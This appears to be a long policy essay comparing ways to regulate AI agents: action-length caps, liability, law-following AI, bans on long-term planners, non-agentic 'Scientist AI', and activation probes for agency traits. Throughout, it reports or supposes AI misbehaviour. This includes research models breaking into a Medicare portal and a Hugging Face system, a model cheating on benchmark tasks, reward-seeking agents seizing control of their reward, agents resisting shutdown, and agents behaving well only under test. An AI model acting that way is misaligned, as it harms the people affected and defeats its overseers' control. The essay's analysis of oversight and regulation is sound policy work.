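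It also undermines the safe set, because one dangerous sequence of 1,000 actions would make every sequence of that length unacceptable. Such a sequence certainly exists for an agent that can run code on a networked computer. Much shorter dangerous sequences exist too, since a few commands can wipe a server.

A regulator could consider only the sequences of actions that the agent is likely to take, using evidence from ordinary use, but those sequences depend on the model, its training and its instructions. A clean record for one agent would therefore be weak evidence about its successor, even if the successor had the same tools. The rule would no longer apply to agents "regardless of how they are developed or operated", and would lose its main advantage over rules about configuration.

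A better measure of the distance between sequences of actions might help. The paper mentions dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences until their steps line up and then adds up the remaining differences. But it needs a distance between individual actions, and the obvious measures are misleading. For example, "delete the test database" and "delete the customer database" differ by one word, but a useful measure would put them far apart because their consequences differ. Those consequences depend on facts about the world that the regulator can't observe.

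### What clean trials can show

The formal argument needs a margin, but a trial only shows whether harm occurred. The result is the same whether an agent came within one step of a disaster or nowhere near one. A regulator would learn more about the margin from near misses than from the absence of harm. Near misses include commands that the controller blocked and attempts to read a password that the task didn't require.

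Trials without harm put an upper bound on the plausible rate of harm. If an agent causes no harm in n independent runs, the highest harm rate p consistent with this at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n (the rule of three). A thousand harmless runs therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million runs. If each run lasted 45 minutes, 1,000 agents working around the clock would need about 94 days. A large company could manage that, but one in a million is not a low rate for a catastrophe, because an agent that people ran a million times a day could cause one every day without contradicting the evidence.

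The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Osogami distrusts tests because an agent may behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, or until a date after its release. Such an agent would have a clean record at every limit too short for its plan to succeed. The cap would still help by denying the agent a longer sequence of actions. But the evidence for raising the cap would be the same good behaviour that Osogami says nobody should trust, so a regulator who shared his fear of deception would never have a reason to raise it.

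He replies that the assumptions have to be judged by empirical study, and that even aviation and nuclear power have occasional failures despite rigorous safety rules. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody could learn from an extinction the way aviation regulators learn from crashes.

Osogami's better reply is to defend the delay. Testing each longer limit would slow the spread of autonomous agents, and he writes that "this is our intention". People also make dangerous mistakes, but they act slowly enough, and on a small enough scale, that others can usually correct them in time. Agents can act much faster and on a larger scale. This argument doesn't need the formal version, because a pause gives someone the chance to notice an error before the agent builds on it, even if nobody can say how risk depends on length. Osogami calls a simple limit on length neither new nor sufficient,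 and offers it as a baseline for further research.

### What counts as one action

In the proposal, an action is an operation that affects the agent's environment, such as a call to an outside program. The reasoning before it doesn't count, however long it takes. Osogami leaves open what a regulator should allow as a single action, and how strict any limit is depends on the answer. An agent that has to delete 500 old files can issue 500 commands, issue one command that covers them all, or write a script and run it. A cap would encourage developers to make each action bigger, and a long script is much harder to check than one deletion. The first step of the argument fails for an action as general as "run this code", because the code could be any program and the developer can't vet it in advance.

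A fixed cap on actions would also loosen as models improved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent might write a whole program in one go where a person would write and revise it in pieces. If the next model does in 500 actions what its predecessor did in 1,000, the same cap allows twice as much work. Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold in a similar way.

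The easiest way around a limit on an agent's actions is to split the task among several agents. If one agent hands out work to 1,000 others and each takes 1,000 actions, the group takes a million actions even though each agent stays within its limit. Osogami proposes counting the group's actions together. When an agent passes its results to another and both continue working, their actions form a branching tree, and with more agents the branches can merge into a graph. A graph of N actions is acceptable if the regulator has good evidence that graphs of N − 1 actions are very safe. A central controller can keep the total, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Agents trying to avoid the limit probably wouldn't do so. Agents can also coordinate without permission, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

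The graph rule also needs to define which agents belong to the same graph. If reading a web page written by another company's agent connects the two agents, a large part of the internet's agents may belong to one graph, which would use up any limit within seconds. If only agents with the same controller count together, a developer can evade the limit by dividing the work between two controllers. When METR measures how long a task is, it treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could do them in parallel. A regulator could similarly count actions together only when later ones depend on earlier ones. That would exempt harmless bulk work, but someone would have to judge which actions depend on which.

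### How long agents work unattended

The best public data on unattended work come from Anthropic, which measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of these stretches last less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The figures cover only interactive use of one product, mostly for programming.

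A cap equivalent to half an hour of work would have been quite well targeted. It would have affected only the rare long runs, which are the ones that worry Osogami, and left the great majority of users alone.

The data on Claude Code give less support to relying on human approval. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

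Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The interruptions are also weak evidence of safety oversight, because their most common causes were missing technical context or corrections (32%) and Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). But the main finding is plausible, because people who have to approve a long series of harmless actions tend to stop reading them. This is a good argument against a limit of one action, but a much weaker one against a limit of several hundred.

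METR's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works unattended. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours when the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, but takes them together as a sign that models could already work more independently than users let them.

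AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. A limit on autonomy that was raised one action at a time would fall behind almost immediately.

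A regulator could not set the limit from the measured horizon alone, however. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

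The November update also found that models remain weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Human review probably adds most in this kind of work and least where a program can check the result. A limit based only on the number of actions would treat both kinds of work the same way.

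### What a cap would have cost the Bun project

A large programming project from May 2026 gives an idea of what could be lost by limiting how far agents act without a human. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time converted Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to the language Rust. They converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, for around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all of which his team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has some reason to present the project favourably.

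For most of the 11 days he monitored the work and read the output. He did not approve individual actions, but when he found a problem he had Claude change the instructions for the whole process. Other copies of Claude, told to look for reasons each change was wrong, reviewed it. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, then showed whether the new code behaved like the old.

The agents made 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes. Sumner gives no count of individual actions, but if each commit took 20, the total was about 130,000. A limit of 1,000 actions for the whole group would then have stopped the project about 130 times, and about every four minutes in the busiest hour, which had 695 commits. A separate limit of 1,000 for each agent might never have applied, because each copy of Claude had a small job, such as fixing one batch of errors. The effect of the same cap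 could therefore depend heavily on whether the regulator counted the agents' actions separately or together.

Stopping the agents would add little time if the reviewer only clicked a button, but the reviewer also has to read what they did. At one minute per action, reviewing all 130,000 would take about 2,170 hours, roughly a working year for one engineer, whether the agents stop after every action or after every thousand. A shorter limit only means that the reviewer finds mistakes sooner. Even with this review, the project would have needed about a third of the labour that Sumner estimates for doing it by hand. But with one reviewer it would have taken a year instead of 11 days, and he says his team would never have accepted a year without other improvements to Bun.

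A long limit would also not have prevented one of the project's early failures. About two minutes after the full translation began, one copy of Claude ran a command that set aside unsaved changes in the agents' shared folder. Another ran the command that restores them, and then came a command that discards unsaved changes altogether. Sumner solved this by telling the agents never to use such commands, which in Osogami's terms narrowed the action space. The episode supports Osogami's idea that developers should carefully choose which actions an agent can take, and gives less support to limiting how many it takes.

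### Grading autonomy by level

Other researchers grade autonomy by level instead of counting actions. A 2025 scheme by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which Anthropic cites, has five levels based on the user's role, from operator to observer. A rule based on roles would not have to define what counts as one action, but a user's role can change in a moment. A Claude Code user who turns on automatic approval goes from deciding on each action to watching the agent work, although the product and the model are the same. A regulator would therefore have to apply the level to each use of an agent, not to the product as a whole.

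In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the software around the model on the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The method's main advantage is that an inspector doesn't have to run the agent, which avoids the cost and danger of trials. But the code can't show everything that limits an agent in practice. For example, Claude Code stops to ask its user for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. That tendency comes at least partly from the model's training, and an inspector who read only the surrounding software would not find it.

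An agent's autonomy also doesn't always match the risk of its actions, which is a problem for both levels and caps. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million actions by its customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Agents that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but the contrast is believable. A limit based on autonomy alone could therefore interrupt the reminder agents but not the riskier laboratory agents.

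A rule could instead require human approval for particular kinds of action, wherever they fall in a sequence. In the same data, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval for those would stop an agent about once every 125 actions. It would not prevent a harmful plan made entirely of reversible steps, so a regulator that shared Osogami's concern would still want to limit the length of a sequence.

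## The case for prohibiting and penalising harmful conduct

Compute thresholds and autonomy limits restrict AI systems that have not yet harmed anyone. The alternative is to leave development alone and penalise harmful conduct. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues for this by analogy. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and nobody responds by regulating hammer factories. The firm adds that rules on how engineers build models would burden small companies without making fraudsters any more liable. It invests in such companies, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

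A law against fraud applies equally whether the fraudster uses a model trained on 10^26 operations, a small distilled model or a telephone. Nobody has to count operations or actions to enforce it, so the loopholes in those counts don't matter, and it places no burden on harmless users. Much of the law already exists, and Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, urges legislators to start with it.

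Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reach a similar position for a different reason. They built DBOT, a group of AI agents that together value a company's shares, and they think it is practically impossible to guarantee that such systems will behave as people intend. They therefore want guardrails around the use and consequences of AI, through both legislation and monitoring by companies. Unlike a16z, which mostly wants less regulation, they are calling for more.

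The hammer comparison works when a person decides to do harm and uses AI as the tool, but it works badly when an agent commits an offence that its user neither ordered nor foresaw. Many crimes require intent, so there may be nobody to convict even though someone was harmed. Lawmakers can respond with rules on particular uses, liability for the damage, or legal duties for the agent itself.

Existing law may also suit AI poorly because legislators wrote it for something else. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this to shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to set up a new expert agency. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in will test how far existing laws apply to AI.

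### Rules on uses and deployers

The European Union's AI Act is the largest use-based law. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, it sorts AI systems by their intended use (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). It bans some uses and requires checks before sale for "high-risk" ones, such as certain uses in courts or schools, so a use-based rule can apply before any harm occurs. There is little evidence yet of how well the high-risk duties work, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

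An agent's intended use is a poor guide to what it will do. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, and selling snacks is not a high-risk use under the Act. But an agent that behaved the same way with access to a firm's bank account could do serious damage, and bookkeeping isn't obviously a high-risk use either.

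An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release can't anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation of systems in real use. This is a good reason to pay attention to conduct, but it also counts against a fixed list of dangerous uses, since whoever writes the list has to predict the same tasks, tools and settings.

Legislators can write broad categories instead of a short list, but broad categories can cover too much. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, highlights the argument that use-based rules sound market-friendly but often cover far more than they seem to. For example, Texas's HB 1709 might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement on social media.

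Rules on deployers also don't cover systems that nobody has deployed. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks of summer 2026 came from models in research and testing, before any outsider had access to them. This is a serious problem for the view that the law should not regulate development, but less of a problem for prohibitions on conduct, because a ban on breaking into computers can apply whether or not the intruding software has been deployed. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further, doubting that regulating uses can deal with the most distinctive risks of frontier AI at all.

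### Liability for harm

Under a liability rule, whoever causes harm has to compensate the victim. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) distinguishes two main versions. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Negligence is much more common, and courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

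Under negligence, a court must decide how much care the company should have taken and how much it took. For an AI agent, this could mean judging the training, the testing and the software around the model, in a field with few settled standards. Under strict liability, the court can ignore the level of care, but it must still establish who caused the harm.

Negligence also doesn't limit how much of a risky activity a careful company does. Suppose each run of an agent costs $1, brings in $1.50 and, even with proper care, does $2 of expected harm to outsiders. A company that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence, so it makes a profit of 50 cents a run and has an incentive to run the agent a million times. Under strict liability it would lose $1.50 a run and stop. Shavell notes that the same weakness applies to research and development, which courts would find hard to include in a standard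 of care. For agents, which a company can copy easily, the number of runs may matter as much as the care taken with each one.

A victim also has to know whom to sue. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the user may all have contributed to the harm. One proposal borrows the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. If a firm's bookkeeping agent sends false invoices to customers, the firm would pay, as it would for a human bookkeeper.

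The comparison with employees is helpful up to a point. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for another, the "principal". The common-law definition given in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) requires a consensual relationship between two persons in which the principal has a right to control the agent. Software is not a person and can't consent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, still finds agency law useful for describing what can go wrong: the agent knows things its principal doesn't, has discretion over how to act, and may not be loyal.

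Kolt is more doubtful about the usual remedies. A principal can offer a human agent a commission, supervise the work and sue over a betrayal. Principals can't rely on a commission to motivate software, and Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may fail too when agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. "Loyalty" may not be the right word, according to a review of Kolt's article on the legal site Jotwell, because apparent disloyalty may come from a sloppy prompt or bad programming. The cause could decide a lawsuit, since users are usually at fault for sloppy prompts and developers for badly trained models.

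### Agents that refuse to break the law

If punishment can't influence an agent, a developer could instead build the agent to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law give AI agents duties about as broad as people's, and require that agents be designed to comply rigorously, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

Suppose the owner of a firm tells her AI bookkeeping agent to backdate some invoices to reduce her taxes. An agent that is only loyal does so, and O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman". A law-following agent refuses, though it can still do the rest of the books. To behave this way reliably, it has to find the relevant law, apply it to the situation, keep up with changes and perhaps consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read and reason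 about laws in ordinary language, with some reliability, so programmers don't have to translate each statute into computer code, which earlier scholars often assumed would be necessary. They add that AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

An agent that knows the law can still break it, because whether an act is legal often depends on facts the agent can't see. Logging in to a server is legal if its owner has given permission and may be a crime otherwise. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test environment could break into a real system without intending to do anything illegal.

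The proposal is most valuable where penalties are least likely to deter misconduct, as in government. Officials and agencies often have legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit may not stop an official from using agents to carry out unlawful orders. A human civil servant might refuse such an order, but a government loses that check if it replaces its civil servants with AI agents that would obey. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power.

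When an agent breaks the law anyway, a human or a company must still be held responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to holding developers, deployers or users liable. The agent would have legal duties without being a legal person with a person's full rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. An unsettled inheritance, for instance, can owe tax. But unlike an inheritance, a typical AI agent has no property to pay with, so giving it a duty does little for a victim unless somebody else must pay for the breach.

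Law-Following AI also regulates development. Its standard comes from laws about conduct, but it requires developers to design agents that meet that standard, and this requirement applies before anyone suffers harm. It has the weakness that Osogami sees in every test of a capable agent, which is that the agent might obey the law during the test and break it later.

### The threat of paying for harm

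A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. For smaller harms, this weakens the most common objection to penalties, which is that they come too late. The objection does hold for human extinction, after which nobody could sue or pay.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, makes this precise. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when the company chooses x to minimise the total cost of care and accidents:

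x + p(x)h

A company under strict liability minimises a different sum. Let q be the probability that someone successfully sues it after an accident, and y its assets, which cap what it can pay:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

If every victim sues (q = 1) and the company can pay in full (y ≥ h), the two sums are equal and the threat of liability leads the company to take the right amount of care in advance. Otherwise it takes too little care.

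Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and reduces the probability of a $10 billion accident by half a percentage point. The precaution is worth 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million to society, and a company certain to pay for the accident would take it. If victims succeed in only 30% of cases, the precaution saves the company $15 million, which is less than it costs, so the company won't take it. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell proposes multiplying damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the company is held liable. Here that raises damages to about $33 billion and makes the precaution worth $50 million to the company.

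That works only if the company has $33 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $5 billion to society but at most $500 million to a company with $100 billion in assets, however large the damages a court awarded. The company would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on the precaution, even though society would benefit by more than that.

### A frontier developer and a small deployer

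Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or prior regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. These factors give quite different results for a company that trains frontier models and for a three-person accounting firm that uses an agent to pay its clients' bills.

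Companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. A regulator that can't see each company's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lenient for the most dangerous. A frontier developer knows far more about its own models than a regulator does, but it may still underestimate the risk. In Shavell's model, a company that underestimates its risk takes too little care even if it would have to pay for all the harm it caused. A regulator that collects incident reports from several developers could know about dangers that each of them has missed. The accounting firm knows which accounts its agent can reach and what a wrong payment would cost, but it knows very little about the model. Liability therefore gives the firm a good reason to limit the agent's access but can't make it fix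 the model.

Neither company could pay for the worst harm it might cause. The developer can cover most ordinary accidents but not a catastrophe. If the accounting firm has $200,000 and its agent loses $5 million of clients' money, the firm can pay only 4% of the loss. Shavell lists several remedies, including requiring anyone who carries on a risky activity to hold minimum assets, and vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer pay for the harm. Making the model's developer share the liability would probably help in the accounting firm's case, since the developer has more money than the firm and more control over the model.

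The accounting firm and the frontier developer differ most in how likely their victims are to sue. The firm's clients would notice missing money and know whom to blame, although they might not sue over an amount smaller than their legal costs. Liability works best when the victim sees the harm, and the victim of a frontier developer's experiment may not notice any.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according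 to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

If OpenAI had said nothing, q might have been close to zero. The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to report it, and a legal deadline for reporting would shorten only the reporting time. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Many may be trivial, but outsiders would be unlikely to have found most of them.

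The Medicare breach also shows that a developer may owe little in damages for a near miss. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. If it reached none, the government may be able to prove little loss beyond the cost of investigating and securing its systems, even though a similar intrusion could have exposed the records of millions of people. A fine for the intrusion itself, whatever the damage, would give a developer a stronger reason to prevent the next one, though it could be imposed only if someone discovered the intrusion.

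Administrative costs favour liability for the accounting firm and matter much less for the developer. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to pay for inspections whether or not anything goes wrong. Inspecting every small business that uses an agent would be very expensive. A government could inspect every frontier developer because there are so few, and the cost would be small compared with the harm at stake.

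Liability is therefore a reasonable main instrument for the accounting firm, provided that insurance or a contribution from the developer covers what the firm can't pay. It isn't enough for the frontier developer. Shavell similarly thought governments should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

His model also shows that governments usually do best to combine liability with regulation. They can then set a lower standard than they would without liability, because the fear of damages leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. When companies are very unlikely to be sued or can pay only a tiny part of the harm, liability adds nothing and only the standard makes them take care. This is roughly the situation for an AI catastrophe. But the same precautions can prevent both small and large accidents. Better isolation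 of test agents would help protect a power grid as well as a statistics portal, so a developer that has to pay damages for small break-ins may also become less likely to cause a large one.

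## The case for regulating how a system is built and what happens inside it

Two AI agents can have the same training compute, the same tools and the same clean record, yet one would let its operator shut it down and the other would resist. A compute threshold treats them alike, an autonomy limit stops both after the same number of actions, and a law on conduct does nothing until one breaks it. People who want to regulate a system's configuration hope to identify, before release, the agent that would resist. Some would restrict the designs that developers may use, while others would measure what happens inside the finished model.

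### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose the strictest rule, under which governments would ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and tightly control the resources needed to build them. The paper's main concern is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a numerical reward.

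Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the argument in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A very capable agent of this kind is good at getting reward, which reaches it through some physical process, such as a person pressing a button. If it seized control of that process, it could give itself the maximum reward forever, and its main remaining problem would be that somebody might interrupt it. Because the chance of interruption never falls to zero, the agent would always have a use for more power and resources.

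Cohen says that this describes a category of agent and doesn't predict that companies will build one. The step most open to doubt is that a trained agent would pursue the reward itself, because it might only keep the habits that earned reward in training. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and he says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why people differ from reward-seeking agents in this way. This unexplained difference is a reason to doubt his conclusion, but it offers little reassurance.

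The ban needs a legal definition of a long-term planning agent. The one given in the interview is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The agent must also be dangerously capable. Testing for dangerous abilities directly could end in disaster, so Cohen and colleagues would ask whether the developer used enough resources in training that the agent might have them. This makes training compute part of the trigger again. Cohen suggested a cut-off of 10 to the power of twenty-something operations, or maybe thirty-something. Depending on the exact number, the cut-off could cover nearly all of today's leading models or none of them.

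"Long" can be defined with a number, at least in training. A common method multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1, which gives the agent a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 that is about 100 steps, and with γ = 0.9999 it is about 10,000. If training consists of separate tasks, their length sets the horizon instead. An inspector could read either figure from the training code. But a short training horizon doesn't guarantee short plans, because a model trained on one-hour tasks can work for a week if a controller program saves its notes and restarts it every hour.

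Cohen has proposed a design called Boxed Myopic AI, which would keep the agent's horizon short. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets during that session. When the person presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, so influencing the outside world wouldn't increase the agent's reward. He concedes that the isolation would be inconvenient for some uses. A bookkeeping agent could give advice but couldn't pay a supplier.

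He also concedes that the ban would stop some harmless systems, and he would exempt those that purely imitate people. In the interview he classed chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Later that month OpenAI released o1, and developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since. A ban that would have affected few products in 2024 could now cover most coding agents, because companies train them to plan and finish long tasks. This makes the proposal more relevant than when Cohen and colleagues made it, but enacting it would also cost much more.

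### AI that predicts but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose that developers instead build a "Scientist AI" that lacks agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. One part generates theories to explain the data it has seen, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If shown a forged invoice, a Scientist AI might put the chance of forgery at 97%, but it would have no goal to advance by blocking the payment.

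An AI that predicts an event, such as an election, may influence the result. If training rewarded it for being right, it could learn to make predictions that come true because people read them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world. They would also ask it what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on anything.

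Proponents of Scientist AI expect it to become safer with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the system closer to it. If they are right, a compute threshold would put stricter duties on the Scientist AIs above it, which would be safer than those below it. But Scientist AI is still a research plan, and the safety claim rests on theory.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. But if the limit is one in a million per action and an agent takes a million independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one harmful result is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Because small risks add up in this way, the guardrail would also need to assess whole sequences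 of actions, which Osogami regulates for the same reason.

A legal distinction between agents and non-agents would be hard to maintain. Suppose a short program lists every payment a firm could make, asks a Scientist AI which one would most probably raise profits, and then makes that payment. The program and the model together are an agent, although the model alone is not. A rule would have to cover the whole system, including software that somebody else writes later. Bengio and colleagues don't draft such a rule, but they list milder restrictions that a regulator could adopt separately: confining an AI's knowledge to one field, reducing the range of actions it can take, and limiting it to planning a short way ahead.

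### Microsoft's rule on shutdown

Companies can also adopt design rules voluntarily. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports. Its main rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), are that models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task if they can finish it only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no evidence of how well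 its models would follow it.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a different shutdown rule, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training, as Osogami notes. An inspector can test a switch by pressing it, whereas accepting shutdown is a disposition of the model, which must leave the switch alone even when it could disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere.

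Osogami's objection that a capable agent may recognise a test also applies to tests of that disposition. Cohen thinks that tricking agents with fake chances to escape could work for years, with hundreds of papers reporting success, before an agent recognised the trick. This risk is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to show.

### Reading agency from a model's activations

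Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose looking inside the model. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking a person. Goal persistence is the degree to which it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

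One proposal is to measure these traits with linear probes. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers record these numbers, the model's activations, while the model works through some scenarios that show more of a trait and others that show less. They then fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a reading of the trait.

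The same approach can change the trait. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a direction associated with, say, persistence, the system makes this adjustment as it runs:

h ← h + αv

A positive α turns persistence up and a negative α turns it down. Suppose a toy model has only two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and one direction, *v* = (0.6, −0.8), serves for both reading and steering. The reading is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Setting α to −0.5 changes the activations to (1.7, 1.4) and lowers the reading to −0.1. In the full proposal, each trait has a slider from −1 to 1, and a controller keeps adjusting α until a second probe gives the chosen reading.

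Boddy and Joseph propose the method but report no experiment on agents. They hypothesise that it would work based on a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representations of its user's age, gender, education and social status. That result is encouraging, but a representation of the user's age is much simpler than persistence, which appears over many steps and may not correspond to any single direction in the model's activations.

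Each model also needs its own probe, because activations differ between models in meaning and often in length. Further training can move a trait to a new direction, and the old probe then measures something else. Boddy and Joseph hope to keep the sliders comparable by defining one unit of α as the push that shifts the reading by one standard deviation across a set of calibration scenarios. But each model has its own standard deviation, so one unit could mean a slight change in an agent whose persistence barely varies across those scenarios and a drastic change in one whose persistence varies a lot. A regulator would need evidence that agents with equal readings behave alike, and would need it again after each round of training. Boddy and Joseph say the approach needs validation across domains and types of agent.

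### Rules based on the readings

If the readings did prove reliable, Boddy and Joseph would use them for several kinds of rule:

- Developers would have to test high-risk agents before release, under adversarial conditions, and show that they stay within a designated level of agency. The model here is the crash test.
- Each sector would have its own limits, so a very capable model could work in a hospital with its agency turned down.
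- Insurers would charge more for agents with high readings in sensitive uses.
- Nobody could develop or deploy an agent above a fixed ceiling, much as governments cap quantities of nuclear material.

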